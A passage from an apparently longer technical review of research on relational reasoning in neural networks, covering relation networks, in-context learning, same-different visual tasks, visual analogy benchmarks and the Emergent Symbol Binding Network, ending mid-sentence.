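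This greatly reduces what the network has to learn. A link between blue and orange squares involves four rows for each colour, which makes 16 pairs of rows. An MLP that takes the whole table has to learn the comparison separately for each pair, while the relation network learns it once. Weyde and Kopparti's extra units also compared every pair of positions, but their comparison was fixed, whereas *g* learns from data what to compare.

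A simpler experiment without the memory gave a similar result. The networks had to output the links in a scene, with 5, 10 or 20 classes and about 5,000 training scenes per class. After 200,000 training steps, the relation networks had an error (cross-entropy) of about 0.01 on new scenes. MLPs of similar size still had an error above 0.2 after a million steps, and the smallest relation network did better than the largest MLP. Raposo and colleagues accept that a large enough MLP with enough data could in principle do as well. Their result therefore concerns what an MLP learns from a given amount of training. Later work on MLPs in matching tasks has tested the extent to which it holds.

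The formula assumes that the input is already divided into objects. To test this assumption, Raposo and colleagues shuffled all the numbers in the table, using the same shuffle for every scene, and put a trainable linear layer in front of the relation network. Trained only on the classification error, this layer learnt to regroup each object's features. The division into objects can therefore be learnt, at least in this simple case, but comparing objects in pairs was still built into the design.

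### When resemblance is enough

By contrast, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a one-shot classifier that uses only resemblance. Inception, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns each labelled photograph and the new one into lists of features, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest match. The classifier scored 87.6% on one-shot classification of ImageNet pictures. Matching networks, which train specifically for one-shot labelling, scored 93.2%, so most of this performance was possible without such training.

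The same method would not help much on Raposo and colleagues' scenes if it compared the raw tables, because two scenes of the same class can have different numbers in every row.

With only one example of each class, a classifier can match a new object by shape or by colour. Ritter and colleagues gave the classifier two labelled pictures, such as a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo, and had it label a silver tuning fork. It chose the label of the object with the same shape in 97% of 30 such cases, and in 68% of 50 cases with pictures from a child psychology laboratory. Fifteen versions of Inception with different random starting weights had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their preference for shape on the laboratory pictures varied considerably. So two networks with the same architecture, the same training data and almost the same accuracy can generalise differently from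 the same example.

### A relation network with no training

Raposo and colleagues trained their network for a very long time before testing it. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, skipped this prior training. For each puzzle, they gave a relation network new random weights and trained it on that puzzle alone.

Each puzzle showed five pictures of simple shapes. One property (shade, number or size) increased steadily from picture to picture, while the others stayed constant or varied at random. The network had to choose the sixth picture from four candidates. An encoder, made of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, turned each picture into a single number *z*. The network then took ten steps of gradient descent to reduce

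*L* = ¼ Σᵢ₌₁⁴ (*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ₊₁ + *θ*)²

where *θ* is an adjustable constant. This loss is low when *z* changes by the same amount between each picture and the next. The network's answer was the candidate that best continued the series, meaning the one with the lowest value of (*z*₅ − *z* + *θ*)².

Average accuracy was 58%, against 25% for guessing. It was 70% for shade, 53% for size and 50% for number, and fell as more of the other properties varied at random. The network did about as well when size increased exponentially or as a square root, and fairly well when shade did. But when a property alternated between two values, accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing. This puzzle is the closest to the infant experiments, because its five pictures follow the pattern ABABA. The step from A to B is the opposite of the step from B to A, so no single value of *θ* fits both unless *z* ignores the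 property.

Barak and Loewenstein found out which parts of the network mattered by leaving some of them at their random starting values:

| Part left at random values | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The constant *θ* | 58% |
| The convolutional layers | 57% |
| The fully connected layers | 34% |
| The whole encoder | 30% |

Random convolutional filters already produce some signals that rise or fall with shade, number or size. Gradient descent changes the weights on a signal most when the signal varies with the order of the pictures, so the output comes to follow whatever rises or falls steadily across them.

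The network had no similar puzzles to memorise and was not given the correct answers, but its loss had built into it the comparison of neighbouring pictures and the assumption that the same relation holds between all of them. The subtraction turned out to be unnecessary. When Barak and Loewenstein replaced it with a general five-layer network that took two pictures' features at a time, accuracy was 59%. That network still used one shared function to compare neighbouring pictures, so the experiment does not show that an untrained network could discover pairwise comparison for itself.

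It also differs from in-context learning because the weights change during the test. When the network kept its weights from one puzzle to the next, 1,000 easy practice puzzles raised its average accuracy to 74% on the property it had practised and lowered it on the other properties.

### When training favours labels in context

Because Raposo and colleagues changed the labels in every episode, memorising them was useless. Chan and colleagues kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or read them from the context. They varied the data to see which the network would do.

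Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by one to label. In "bursty" sequences, the class of the last image appeared three times among the eight. A second class also appeared three times, so that the network could not simply choose the most common label. In the other sequences, the images were random, so the context rarely helped.

Several properties of the data made transformers rely more on context:

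- more bursty sequences
- more classes, from 100 up to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored characters
- several possible labels for a class, with only one of them used in any given sequence
- more variation within a class, such as 20 people's drawings of a character in place of a single image.

More classes and greater variation in the images make memorisation harder, and labels that change make it less reliable. Variation makes the whole task harder, so Chan and colleagues were surprised that it hindered memorisation more than it hindered the use of context.

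In most of these experiments, in-weight learning got worse as in-context learning improved. The two coexisted when some classes were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made a class's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, so α = 0 makes all classes equally common. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, a transformer memorised the ten most common classes and still labelled new classes from context.

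This tests resemblance, because the network has to match one drawing of a character to another. The usual version also gives four examples of each class. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to a one-example test, training small transformers on contexts with two labelled images, only one of which is from the correct class.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with a plain recurrent network or an LSTM, using 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. They tried 15 training settings for each version, with two layers and with twelve, and none of the recurrent networks rose above chance on the in-context test. The transformers were also as good or slightly better at in-weight learning, so the recurrent networks' failure is hard to explain as a preference for memorisation. Chan and colleagues left the cause open. The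 networks were only roughly matched in size, with about 831,000 weights in the 12-layer transformer and about 628,000 in the 12-layer LSTM.

The memory network in Raposo and colleagues' experiment was also built around an LSTM, and it succeeded, probably for two reasons. Its training rewarded only the use of context, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* argues that such training can make any sequence model learn from its input. It also had an external memory with 128 slots, which it searched by comparing a query vector with the contents of each slot, a method very similar to attention.

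### Recurrent and state-space networks in later comparisons

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated the image experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. On average, the recurrent networks memorised the labels and failed the in-context test, as in the earlier study. But in the best runs, all three types (plain, LSTM and GRU) learnt to use the context when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty. Lee and colleagues attributed this to lucky training settings, but it still shows that the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of recurrent networks.

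The other architectures' use of context also did not depend simply on whether they had attention. When 50% of sequences were bursty, a Llama 2-style transformer strongly favoured context, and so did Hyena, an alternative to attention. A GPT-2-style transformer did so consistently only when 90% were bursty. RetNet, another alternative to attention, learnt to use context in just 2 of 108 runs when every sequence was bursty. Yet all 13 architectures learnt from context in separate tasks where each prompt had new pairings or a new function to learn, which made memorisation impossible.

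*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that transformers which reused their layers, or gained layers during training, favoured context more than an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), networks learnt to distinguish 20 characters from five examples of each. Starting weights learnt from related tasks considerably narrowed the gaps between architectures, although LSTMs still struggled.

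More recent work has concentrated on state-space models, such as Mamba. Like recurrent networks, these compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) analysed how a randomly initialised Mamba model learns to fit a linear function from examples in its input, which shows that such models can acquire in-context learning. In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) use the gate, which controls how quickly older information fades, to explain why these models often memorise first.

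In Tong and colleagues' simplest task, each of *P* items has a usual label, but every label in the context is reversed with probability *ε*. The right answer is the label in the context, so memorisation gives an accuracy of only 1 − *ε*. At the start of training, the tendency to retrieve the label from context grows at

*Pα*² / ((1 − 2*ε*)(1 + *α*)²)

times the rate of the tendency to memorise. Here *α* is the fraction of a labelled item's trace that remains when the query arrives. With 100 items and 10% of labels reversed, the two rates are equal when *α* is about 0.1. If half of the trace fades at each step, a label four steps back is already below that level, and memorisation grows faster. The formula also fits two of Chan and colleagues' findings about data, since more items and less reliable labels both favour the use of context.

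The model eventually escapes memorisation, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1/*α*, and *α* shrinks exponentially with distance. Tong and colleagues saw the same effect in larger state-space models that had to look up items in lists of up to 512 pairs. Memorisation alone would score 43%. Models with weak gates reached perfect accuracy, while those with strong gates never got past memorisation during training. However, when the relevant pairs were near the end of the list, models with strong gates coped better with lists longer than those in training.

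Gating may partly explain why Chan and colleagues' LSTMs failed, since an LSTM also has gates that let information fade. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain recurrent networks had no gates and failed too.

A fixed-size state can also be too small. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied networks that must find one of *R* earlier items by its content. They proved that attention needs its width to grow only with the logarithm of *R*, whereas the state-space models they analysed need a state that grows almost in proportion to *R*. In their experiments, as *R* rose from 8 to 128, the required width stayed between 10 and 24 for a transformer but grew rapidly for Mamba-2. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the failures in Chan and colleagues' experiment, because the context had only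 eight labelled images.

The advantage reversed when the relevant item was always a fixed number of steps back. On one such task, the smallest transformer that did well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. Arda and colleagues' tasks required numerical predictions from noisy data, so they are quite different from a relational test. But the positions to compare in "p q q r s" are also fixed, so a state-space model's difficulty in finding items by content may matter less there than it does for labels in context.

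## Same or different: image networks on unfamiliar shapes

The shapes in a picture can be anywhere, unlike the letters in "p q q r s", so a network has to find them before it can tell whether they are the same. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when this research began, were surprisingly bad at this task.

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. At each location in the picture, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and sums the results, and the sum is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern. A filter for vertical edges therefore detects them anywhere in the picture. Sameness has no such pattern, because a pair of identical stars and a pair of identical squiggles are both "same" even though the two pairs look very different.

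A filter can still detect a match if it covers both shapes, as filters in a network's later layers often do. If the weights in its right half are those of its left half with the signs reversed, two identical shapes cancel out, whatever they look like. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) calls this a subtraction template. It works for any pair of shapes, but only when one is at a particular distance and direction from the other. Two shapes of 4 × 4 pixels can have about 1,400 relative positions in a 30 × 30 image and about 62,000 in a 180 × 180 image, and each relative position needs its own template.

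### Millions of pictures, and still no rule

Kim and colleagues began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems from 2011. Each picture contains a few closed black curves, and the network must decide whether they follow a rule. Some rules concern position, such as whether one shape is inside another, and others concern sameness. For each problem, they trained nine convolutional networks on a million pictures and tested them on another million. Even the best networks did worse on the sameness problems than on the position problems, and they barely beat guessing on some of the sameness problems. In the hardest problem, one shape had to be the mirror image of the other. People had learnt that rule from about six examples on average.

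The SVRT problems differ in both their pictures and their rules, so Kim and colleagues made a second set, parametric SVRT (PSVRT), that uses the same pictures for both kinds of rule. Each picture has two or more small squares of random pixels on a blank background. In the position task, the network must say whether the squares lie side by side or one above the other. In the sameness task, it must say whether any two are identical. For each image size, they trained a new network ten times from different random weights, using 20 million pictures each time. The network always learnt the position task almost at once. On the sameness task, accuracy stayed at 50% in more than half of the runs when the image was larger than 60 × 60 pixels.

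Larger squares did not make the task harder, although there are only 512 possible 3 × 3 squares and about 560 trillion 7 × 7 ones. So the networks cannot have relied on memorising particular squares. Larger images did make it harder, as one would expect if the networks needed a template for each relative position. The fit is not perfect, because accuracy also fell when there were more squares in the picture, which should make little difference to a template. PSVRT in this form also tests learning more than generalisation. Only 65,536 different 4 × 4 squares exist, and each occurred hundreds of times in training. (A later section covers how MLPs do on PSVRT.)

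Kim and colleagues then separated the squares for the network by putting each in its own image. They fed the images to two copies of the same convolutional network and had a classifier compare the outputs. This "Siamese" network learnt the sameness task within five million examples at every image size. Most of the difficulty had therefore been in separating the two objects.

A relation network without such help did no better than the ordinary convolutional networks, and at the largest image size it never learnt the task. The same design worked well on Raposo and colleagues' scenes, but those scenes came as tables with one row per object. In an image, the relation network treats each location in a grid of convolutional outputs as an object, and a location may hold half a shape, two shapes or only background.

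In another test, the relation network learnt to compare coloured shapes from a training set that left out one combination of colour and shape. The set might include cyan circles and green squares, for example, but no cyan squares. The network's accuracy rose to about 90% on the combinations in training and stayed at chance on the missing one. But the training set had only 11 combinations, so the lack of variety may explain the failure as much as the architecture does.

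### From familiar shapes to new ones

Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers took up the question in 2022 with stronger networks, using ResNets, which are very deep convolutional networks, that had already trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. They created nine new versions of the basic SVRT sameness problem, with features such as arrows, irregular polygons and random colours. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, write that these networks did well on new pictures of the types they had trained on, but much worse on other types. On pictures made of lines, ResNets with 50 and 152 layers both performed at chance.

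This looked like strong evidence against convolutional networks, and perhaps against standard networks in general. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared a 50-layer ResNet with a vision transformer, which applies attention between patches of an image. Some networks started from random weights, while others were pretrained on ImageNet or with CLIP, a method that had trained them to match images to captions using 400 million pairs.

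All the networks then trained on 6,400 pictures of object pairs, using 1,200 different objects. The test used 100 objects of the same kind that had not appeared in those pictures, and also objects of three other kinds. From random weights, both architectures were at chance on new squiggles. The CLIP versions were nearly perfect on new objects of the same kind, but their accuracy on other kinds depended on what they had trained on:

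| Objects in the 6,400 pictures | ResNet, same kind | ResNet, other kinds | Vision transformer, same kind | Vision transformer, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 97.7% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 97.4% | 88.9% | 99.4% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 98.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 97.3% | 67.6% | 100% | 72.6% |

The best result came from a vision transformer trained on squiggles, though one of its five training runs did considerably worse. But averaged across all four training sets, the two architectures scored almost the same on kinds of object they weren't trained on, with about 79% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The training pictures made a much bigger difference than the architecture.

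One reason is that a network trained on the pictures of coloured shapes could get every answer right by comparing colours alone, because two different objects always differed in colour as well as in texture and shape. A vision transformer trained on these pictures from random weights scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, but only 66.2% once Tartaglini and colleagues removed the colour. Even the CLIP version called 89% of pairs "same" when they matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on plain grey shapes, it did so for only 2%. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so a network that learns from them has to compare shapes.

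The CLIP transformers also scored 80–90% on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, with no further training. The objects had been turned at random, so two identical objects never matched pixel for pixel. This rules out the simplest explanation of the earlier scores, that the network just looked for identical pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues could not determine why CLIP helped so much. The reason may have been the number of training pictures, their variety, or captions with phrases like "two of". They also cannot rule out that CLIP's training pictures included objects like those in the test.

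In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) examined the internal processing of vision transformers of this kind. In the early layers of the CLIP version, attention stays mostly within each object, and the network represents the object's colour and shape separately. From about the sixth of twelve layers, attention runs between objects. When the network had to compare two pairs, as in relational match-to-sample, attention within pairs likewise peaked before attention between them. A transformer trained from random weights had no clear division between these stages.

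To check that the network used these records, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour record of one object with that of another, which could change the answer from "different" to "same". They then inserted new records for colours and shapes that the network had never encountered. The comparison still worked well if the new record was a sum of familiar ones, but failed if it was made of random numbers. The comparison is therefore fairly abstract, but it falls short of a true identity rule, which would work on any record.

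Separating the objects does not guarantee generalisation either. Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, built a twin network from two copies of AlexNet, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each copy received one object, so the network did not have to locate the objects. After training on pairs that could match in colour, texture or shape, it scored at most 62% on new colours and textures and no more than 55% in the other conditions. People scored about 80% after 256 training trials.

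### Training a network to generalise

Gupta and colleagues kept the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues had used and changed how they learnt. Ordinary training reduces the error on the pictures the network has just processed. The alternative, meta-learning, adjusts the weights so that practice on some pictures improves performance on others. It repeats three steps:

1. A copy of the network practises on a few labelled pictures of one type, such as polygons. It starts with the shared weights *θ* and takes one step of gradient descent, to *φ* = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*), where *L* is its error on the practice pictures and *α* is the step size.
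2. The copy, with its new weights *φ*, labels three other pictures of the same type.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the shared weights *θ* to reduce the error that the copy made on those three pictures.

Each round of practice had 4, 6, 8 or 10 pictures, half of them "same" and half "different". Each of the ten types of picture had 1,000 rounds, or about 100,000 pictures in all. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues pooled the same pictures and trained identical networks on them in the ordinary way.

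With ordinary training, accuracy on new pictures of the same ten types was close to 50% at all three network depths. The only clear exceptions came from a two-layer network, which scored 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines. With meta-learning, a six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten types. Gupta and colleagues then withheld one type at a time. Accuracy on the withheld type was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten, and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but the network still did better than chance on them, unlike Puebla and Bowers's much larger ResNets.

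Their explanation is that meta-learning favours whatever carries over from one set of pictures to another. The angles of a particular polygon may help with the practice pictures but are little use on the next three, whereas comparing the two shapes helps with both.

Since the networks and pictures were identical, this is good evidence that how a network is trained can determine whether it generalises. The comparison was not completely even, because the meta-learned network also trained on a few labelled pictures of the withheld type before its test. Those pictures could hardly have taught it sameness from nothing, but they may have helped it adjust to the new shapes. It saw at least four examples and its weights were updated, which is more help than a one-example test allows. Ordinary training does not always fail so badly, either, since Tartaglini and colleagues' ResNets, trained from random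 weights, did better than chance on every kind of object except squiggles.

### One row of pictures as the example

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, gave networks and people a test much closer to "p q q r s". Their SimplifiedRPM is a cut-down version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the grid puzzles common in intelligence tests. The example is a single row of three panels that follows a rule, such as all objects having the same shape while their number and position vary. The networks and people then choose which of two new rows follows the same rule.

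Each of the 40 rules applied a relation (such as "constant") to a property (such as shape). The networks started from random weights and learnt to classify rows by rule, training on 35 of the rules, with about 10,000 rows for each. The test used the other five rules, with no further training. A network turned the example and the two choices into lists of numbers, and its answer was the choice whose list was closer to the example's.

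All four architectures scored above the 50% expected from guessing. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which applies one shared module for relations to every property of the objects, was the most accurate, followed in order by a vision transformer, a version of the relation network, and a 50-layer ResNet.

Shang and colleagues also tested 25 people on 13 pairs of rules. Their average error was 27.0%, and SCL's error on the same puzzles was 26.8%. The same pairs tended to be difficult for both people and SCL (a rank correlation of 0.62), and people took longer on the pairs where SCL made more errors (0.90). The similar averages do not mean that they learnt in a similar way, since SCL had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled rows and the people had no training on the rules.

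The test rules were also new combinations of familiar parts. A network that had not been trained on "constant shape" might have learnt "constant number" and other rules about shape. Shang and colleagues could predict the errors from how the networks represented the rows internally. Rows that follow the same rule form a cluster, and accuracy depended mainly on the distance between two clusters relative to their spread. Training on 35 rules had pushed even the clusters for unseen rules further apart, most of all in SCL.

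### One change, applied to a new object

The networks described so far learnt their tasks from thousands of pictures or more. Large multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, are trained very extensively on other material and can attempt a visual puzzle without any training on it. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested these models with analogies that a three-year-old can solve. Each puzzle gives one example, an everyday object shown before and after a change in colour, size, number, rotation or reflection. The model must then pick the picture in which a different object has changed in the same way.

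KiVA has three stages of questions about each change. The first is about what kind of change occurred, such as a change in number, and chance accuracy is 25%. The second is about exactly how the object changed, such as "one more", and the third is the analogy itself. Chance accuracy is 33% for each of these. The main comparison included 250 adults, 42 children aged three to five, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS.

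Adults were nearly perfect on all five types of change. Children also did well on all five, with slightly lower scores on rotation. The best model, o1, was strongest on colour and size, and did worse than the children on number and reflection. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than chance on the analogies. In a harder version, where the new object also started with a different size, colour, number or orientation, children could not do the task and o1 came close to adults only on colour.

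Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, later ran three models on 700 KiVA tasks:

| Model | Kind of change | Exact change | Analogy | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% |

Gemini and Claude were equally good at describing the change, but Gemini was more than twice as accurate on the analogy. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply the rule. Das and colleagues note that KiVA is public, so the models may have trained on it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score much higher.

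KiVA is also not difficult for a network designed for it. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) reports 95.9% accuracy for an entry that came second in a KiVA competition. The entry was a Siamese network like Kim and colleagues', but with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional layers.

### Did the model miss the objects or the relation?

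A model may get a visual analogy wrong because it misreads the pictures, fails to infer the rule, or infers the rule but fails to apply it. Yiu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving models the correct rule in words before the analogy. The models still often failed on number, rotation and reflection, so inferring the rule was not their only problem.

o1 did better on colour, size and number when it received the pictures separately than when they were combined in one image, which suggests that it had been mixing up the objects. Separating the pictures made no significant difference on rotation and reflection. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS failed at something more basic, reporting a change every time Yiu and colleagues showed them an object that had not changed.

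*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates inferring a change from applying it. The researchers edited a photograph in one to four steps, such as a rotation followed by a colour shift, and showed models the original and the result. The model then had to answer a question about how a second photograph would look after the same edits. In two easier conditions, they either told the model exactly which edits to apply or showed it the edited second photograph. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

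| Model | Edits | From the example | Told the edits | Shown the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 51.3% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2 | 32.1% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 | 58.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 34.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4 | 30.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |

The last column measures how well a model perceives images. The gap between the last two columns measures how much accuracy it loses in applying a known rule, and the gap between "told" and "from the example" measures how much it loses in inferring the rule. With two edits, Qwen lost almost nothing in applying the rule but 34 percentage points in inferring it. With four edits, both models had trouble applying the rule and inferring it. The scores in the last column may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues kept only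 questions that at least one of two other models could answer when shown the result.

Larger commercial models had the same difficulty. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.4% with one edit and 30.7% with four, while people scored 100% and 90% on a small sample of the questions. The people knew what kinds of edit were possible, which must have made the rule easier to infer.

*VisAnalog* and *KiVA* seem to reach different conclusions about how much it helps to give a model the rule. They tested different models, but the answer format may matter too. *VisAnalog* presents the options in words, while *KiVA* presents them as pictures, so a model in *KiVA* can apply the rule correctly and still misread the options.

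Models from the end of 2025 were still weak at basic vision. On *BabyVision* (2026), a test of elementary visual skills such as following a path through a maze, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. A low score on a visual analogy is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to reason about relations, unless the same model can answer questions about the same pictures.

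A model may also detect the relation but match on something else. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested this with a form of relational match-to-sample. The samples have a small-large-small pattern and a made-up name, and the model must pick which of two new pictures the name also fits. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other has the original objects without the pattern. Both answers are reasonable, so the choice measures preference more than ability. The models' internal codes for the pictures were grouped by object in early layers and more by relation in late layers. This change came earlier and was sharper in larger models and in those that chose the relation more often.

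## Networks built to keep relations apart from objects

A network that can match on either objects or relations may match on the wrong one. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by designing networks in which the part that produces the answer receives comparisons between objects but never the objects' own features. The best-known example is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb and colleagues designed to learn a rule from a handful of characters and apply it to others.

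They tested it on four tasks with their 100 pictures of written characters. Three of the tasks were same-different, relational match-to-sample and identity rules, which included AAA as well as ABA and ABB. The fourth was distribution-of-three, in which the first row has three different characters and the second row has two of them, in any order. The network must pick the missing one from four choices.

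Relational match-to-sample and the identity-rules task each give one complete example, like the "p q q" in "p q q r s", before the choice. Distribution-of-three also begins with a complete row, but its rule never changes, so the row only shows which characters to use. The same-different task gives no example.

### One ABA problem, step by step

The ESBN has three main parts. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. An LSTM controller gives the answer. A memory sits between them, and each of its entries pairs a key written by the controller with a value, the embedding of one picture.

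Suppose that the first row is "p q p", the second row begins "r s", and r is one of the four choices. The network receives the nine pictures one at a time:

1. When p arrives, the controller writes a key, *k*₁, and the memory stores it with p's embedding.
2. When q arrives, the network compares its embedding with p's using a dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. The match is poor, so *k*₁ returns to the controller with a low confidence value. The memory stores q with a new key, *k*₂.
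3. The second p matches the first, so *k*₁ returns with high confidence. The controller now has the information that the third character is the same as the first.
4. The characters r and s match nothing earlier. The memory stores them with the keys *k*₄ and *k*₅.
5. When r appears among the choices, *k*₄ returns with high confidence. After an ABA row, the right choice is the one that retrieves *k*₄. After an ABB row, it is the one that retrieves *k*₅.

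What the controller receives at each step is

*g* Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight given to memory entry *i*. A softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The confidence value *c*ᵢ is a separate score between 0 and 1, calculated from the same dot product and appended to the key (‖). The gate *g* controls how much gets through. The embeddings affect only *w* and *c*, so the controller never receives them.

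The ESBN needs the confidence value when a poor match is the only one available. In the same-different task, the memory holds one entry when the second character arrives, so that entry's weight is 1 whether or not the characters match. Without the confidence value, the ESBN scored 50% on this task. Its accuracy did not fall on distribution-of-three or the identity rules, which require only finding the best match.

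Webb and colleagues also examined the keys in a network that had learnt distribution-of-three from five characters. The keys for the first three images were almost the same for new characters as for those five, so they seemed to work like symbols for "first image", "second image" and "third image". The design makes this likely, because the controller's only information about a character is how well it matches the others.

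### Learning from two or five characters

Most of the training sets had 10,000 problems, but with five characters there are only 480 different problems in relational match-to-sample and 360 in distribution-of-three. With two characters, there are only four same-different problems. The identity-rules set for five characters had 8,640 problems, including some duplicates. The ESBN went through each set between 50 and 200 times.

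It averaged at least 95% on all four tasks, however few characters it had trained on. The other networks used the same type of encoder but did much worse when training included very few characters:

| Network | Same-different, 2 characters | Match-to-sample, 5 characters | Distribution-of-three, 5 characters | Identity rules, 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
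| Transformer | 72.3% | 79.8% | 32.1% | 67.1% |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3% | 80.1% | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| LSTM | 54.8% | 60.7% | 34.8% | 62.5% |
| PrediNet | 61.6% | 68.4% | 27.8% | 59.9% |
| Relation network | 66.8% | 79.6% | 26.5% | 41.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

PrediNet is inspired by predicate logic. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes it as computing a fixed number of relations for a fixed number of object pairs. The Neural Turing Machine is an LSTM with an external memory that it can search by similarity. This memory makes it similar to the ESBN, but its controller receives the embeddings directly. Its low scores suggest that a searchable memory is not enough unless the controller is kept separate from the embeddings.

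The other networks could also learn the identity rules, so the ESBN's main advantage was that it needed less variety in its training data. With 15 characters in training, the transformer, LSTM and Neural Turing Machine all scored between 92% and 94% on the other 85. The relation network scored 49%, but with ten times as many training problems it reached 99.7% in one condition with unseen characters.

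It also learnt faster. With all 100 characters in training, it became nearly perfect on the training problems within 100 to 200 weight updates, or 3,200 to 6,400 problems. The others took thousands or tens of thousands of updates on every task except same-different.

In a companion paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) had the ESBN produce the missing character in distribution-of-three instead of choosing it. They trained it on as few as three characters, which allow only 36 problems, and it was still nearly perfect on problems with new characters. But they had first trained its encoder and decoder to reproduce all 100 characters, so the test characters were new only to the rule-learning part of the network.

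### How much normalisation contributed

All the scores in the table include an extra step called temporal context normalisation. For each number in the embeddings, it subtracts the mean over the pictures in the problem and divides by the standard deviation:

*z*′ₜ = (*z*ₜ − *μ*) / *σ*

A learned scale and shift follow, and these are the same for every problem. The step removes what the pictures in a problem have in common and keeps the differences between them. It also puts new characters in roughly the same numerical range as old ones. With five characters in training, it made a large difference:

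| Network | Same-different, with | Same-different, without | Identity rules, with | Identity rules, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100% | 49.8% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Transformer | 100% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 38.6% |
| Relation network | 99.9% | 50.5% | 41.4% | 25.4% |
| Neural Turing Machine | 66.7% | 57.0% | 64.9% | 25.0% |
| LSTM | 69.4% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| PrediNet | 67.2% | 90.0% | 59.9% | 32.2% |

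In the same-different task, the normalisation performs much of the comparison. If the two pictures are identical, each equals their mean, so every number becomes zero before the shift. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for every pair of identical pictures, whatever the characters are. In relational match-to-sample, Webb and colleagues normalised each pair separately, with the same effect.

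The ESBN's perfect score after four training problems therefore depends heavily on this step. Without it, the network never rose above chance on same-different, even when trained on all 100 characters. Webb and colleagues note that other training settings might have helped.

The identity-rules result depends much less on normalisation. The ESBN still scored 95% without it, and because the nine pictures are normalised together, the step does not reveal which ones match. This result is therefore better evidence for separating objects from relations.

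### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, treat the ESBN as one case of a more general principle. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to reasoning. If the input *X* consists of objects *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, what passes is a set of comparisons

*R* = { *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) }, for every pair with *i* ≠ *j*

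Nothing useful is lost if *R* contains as much information about the right answer, *Y*, as the whole input does:

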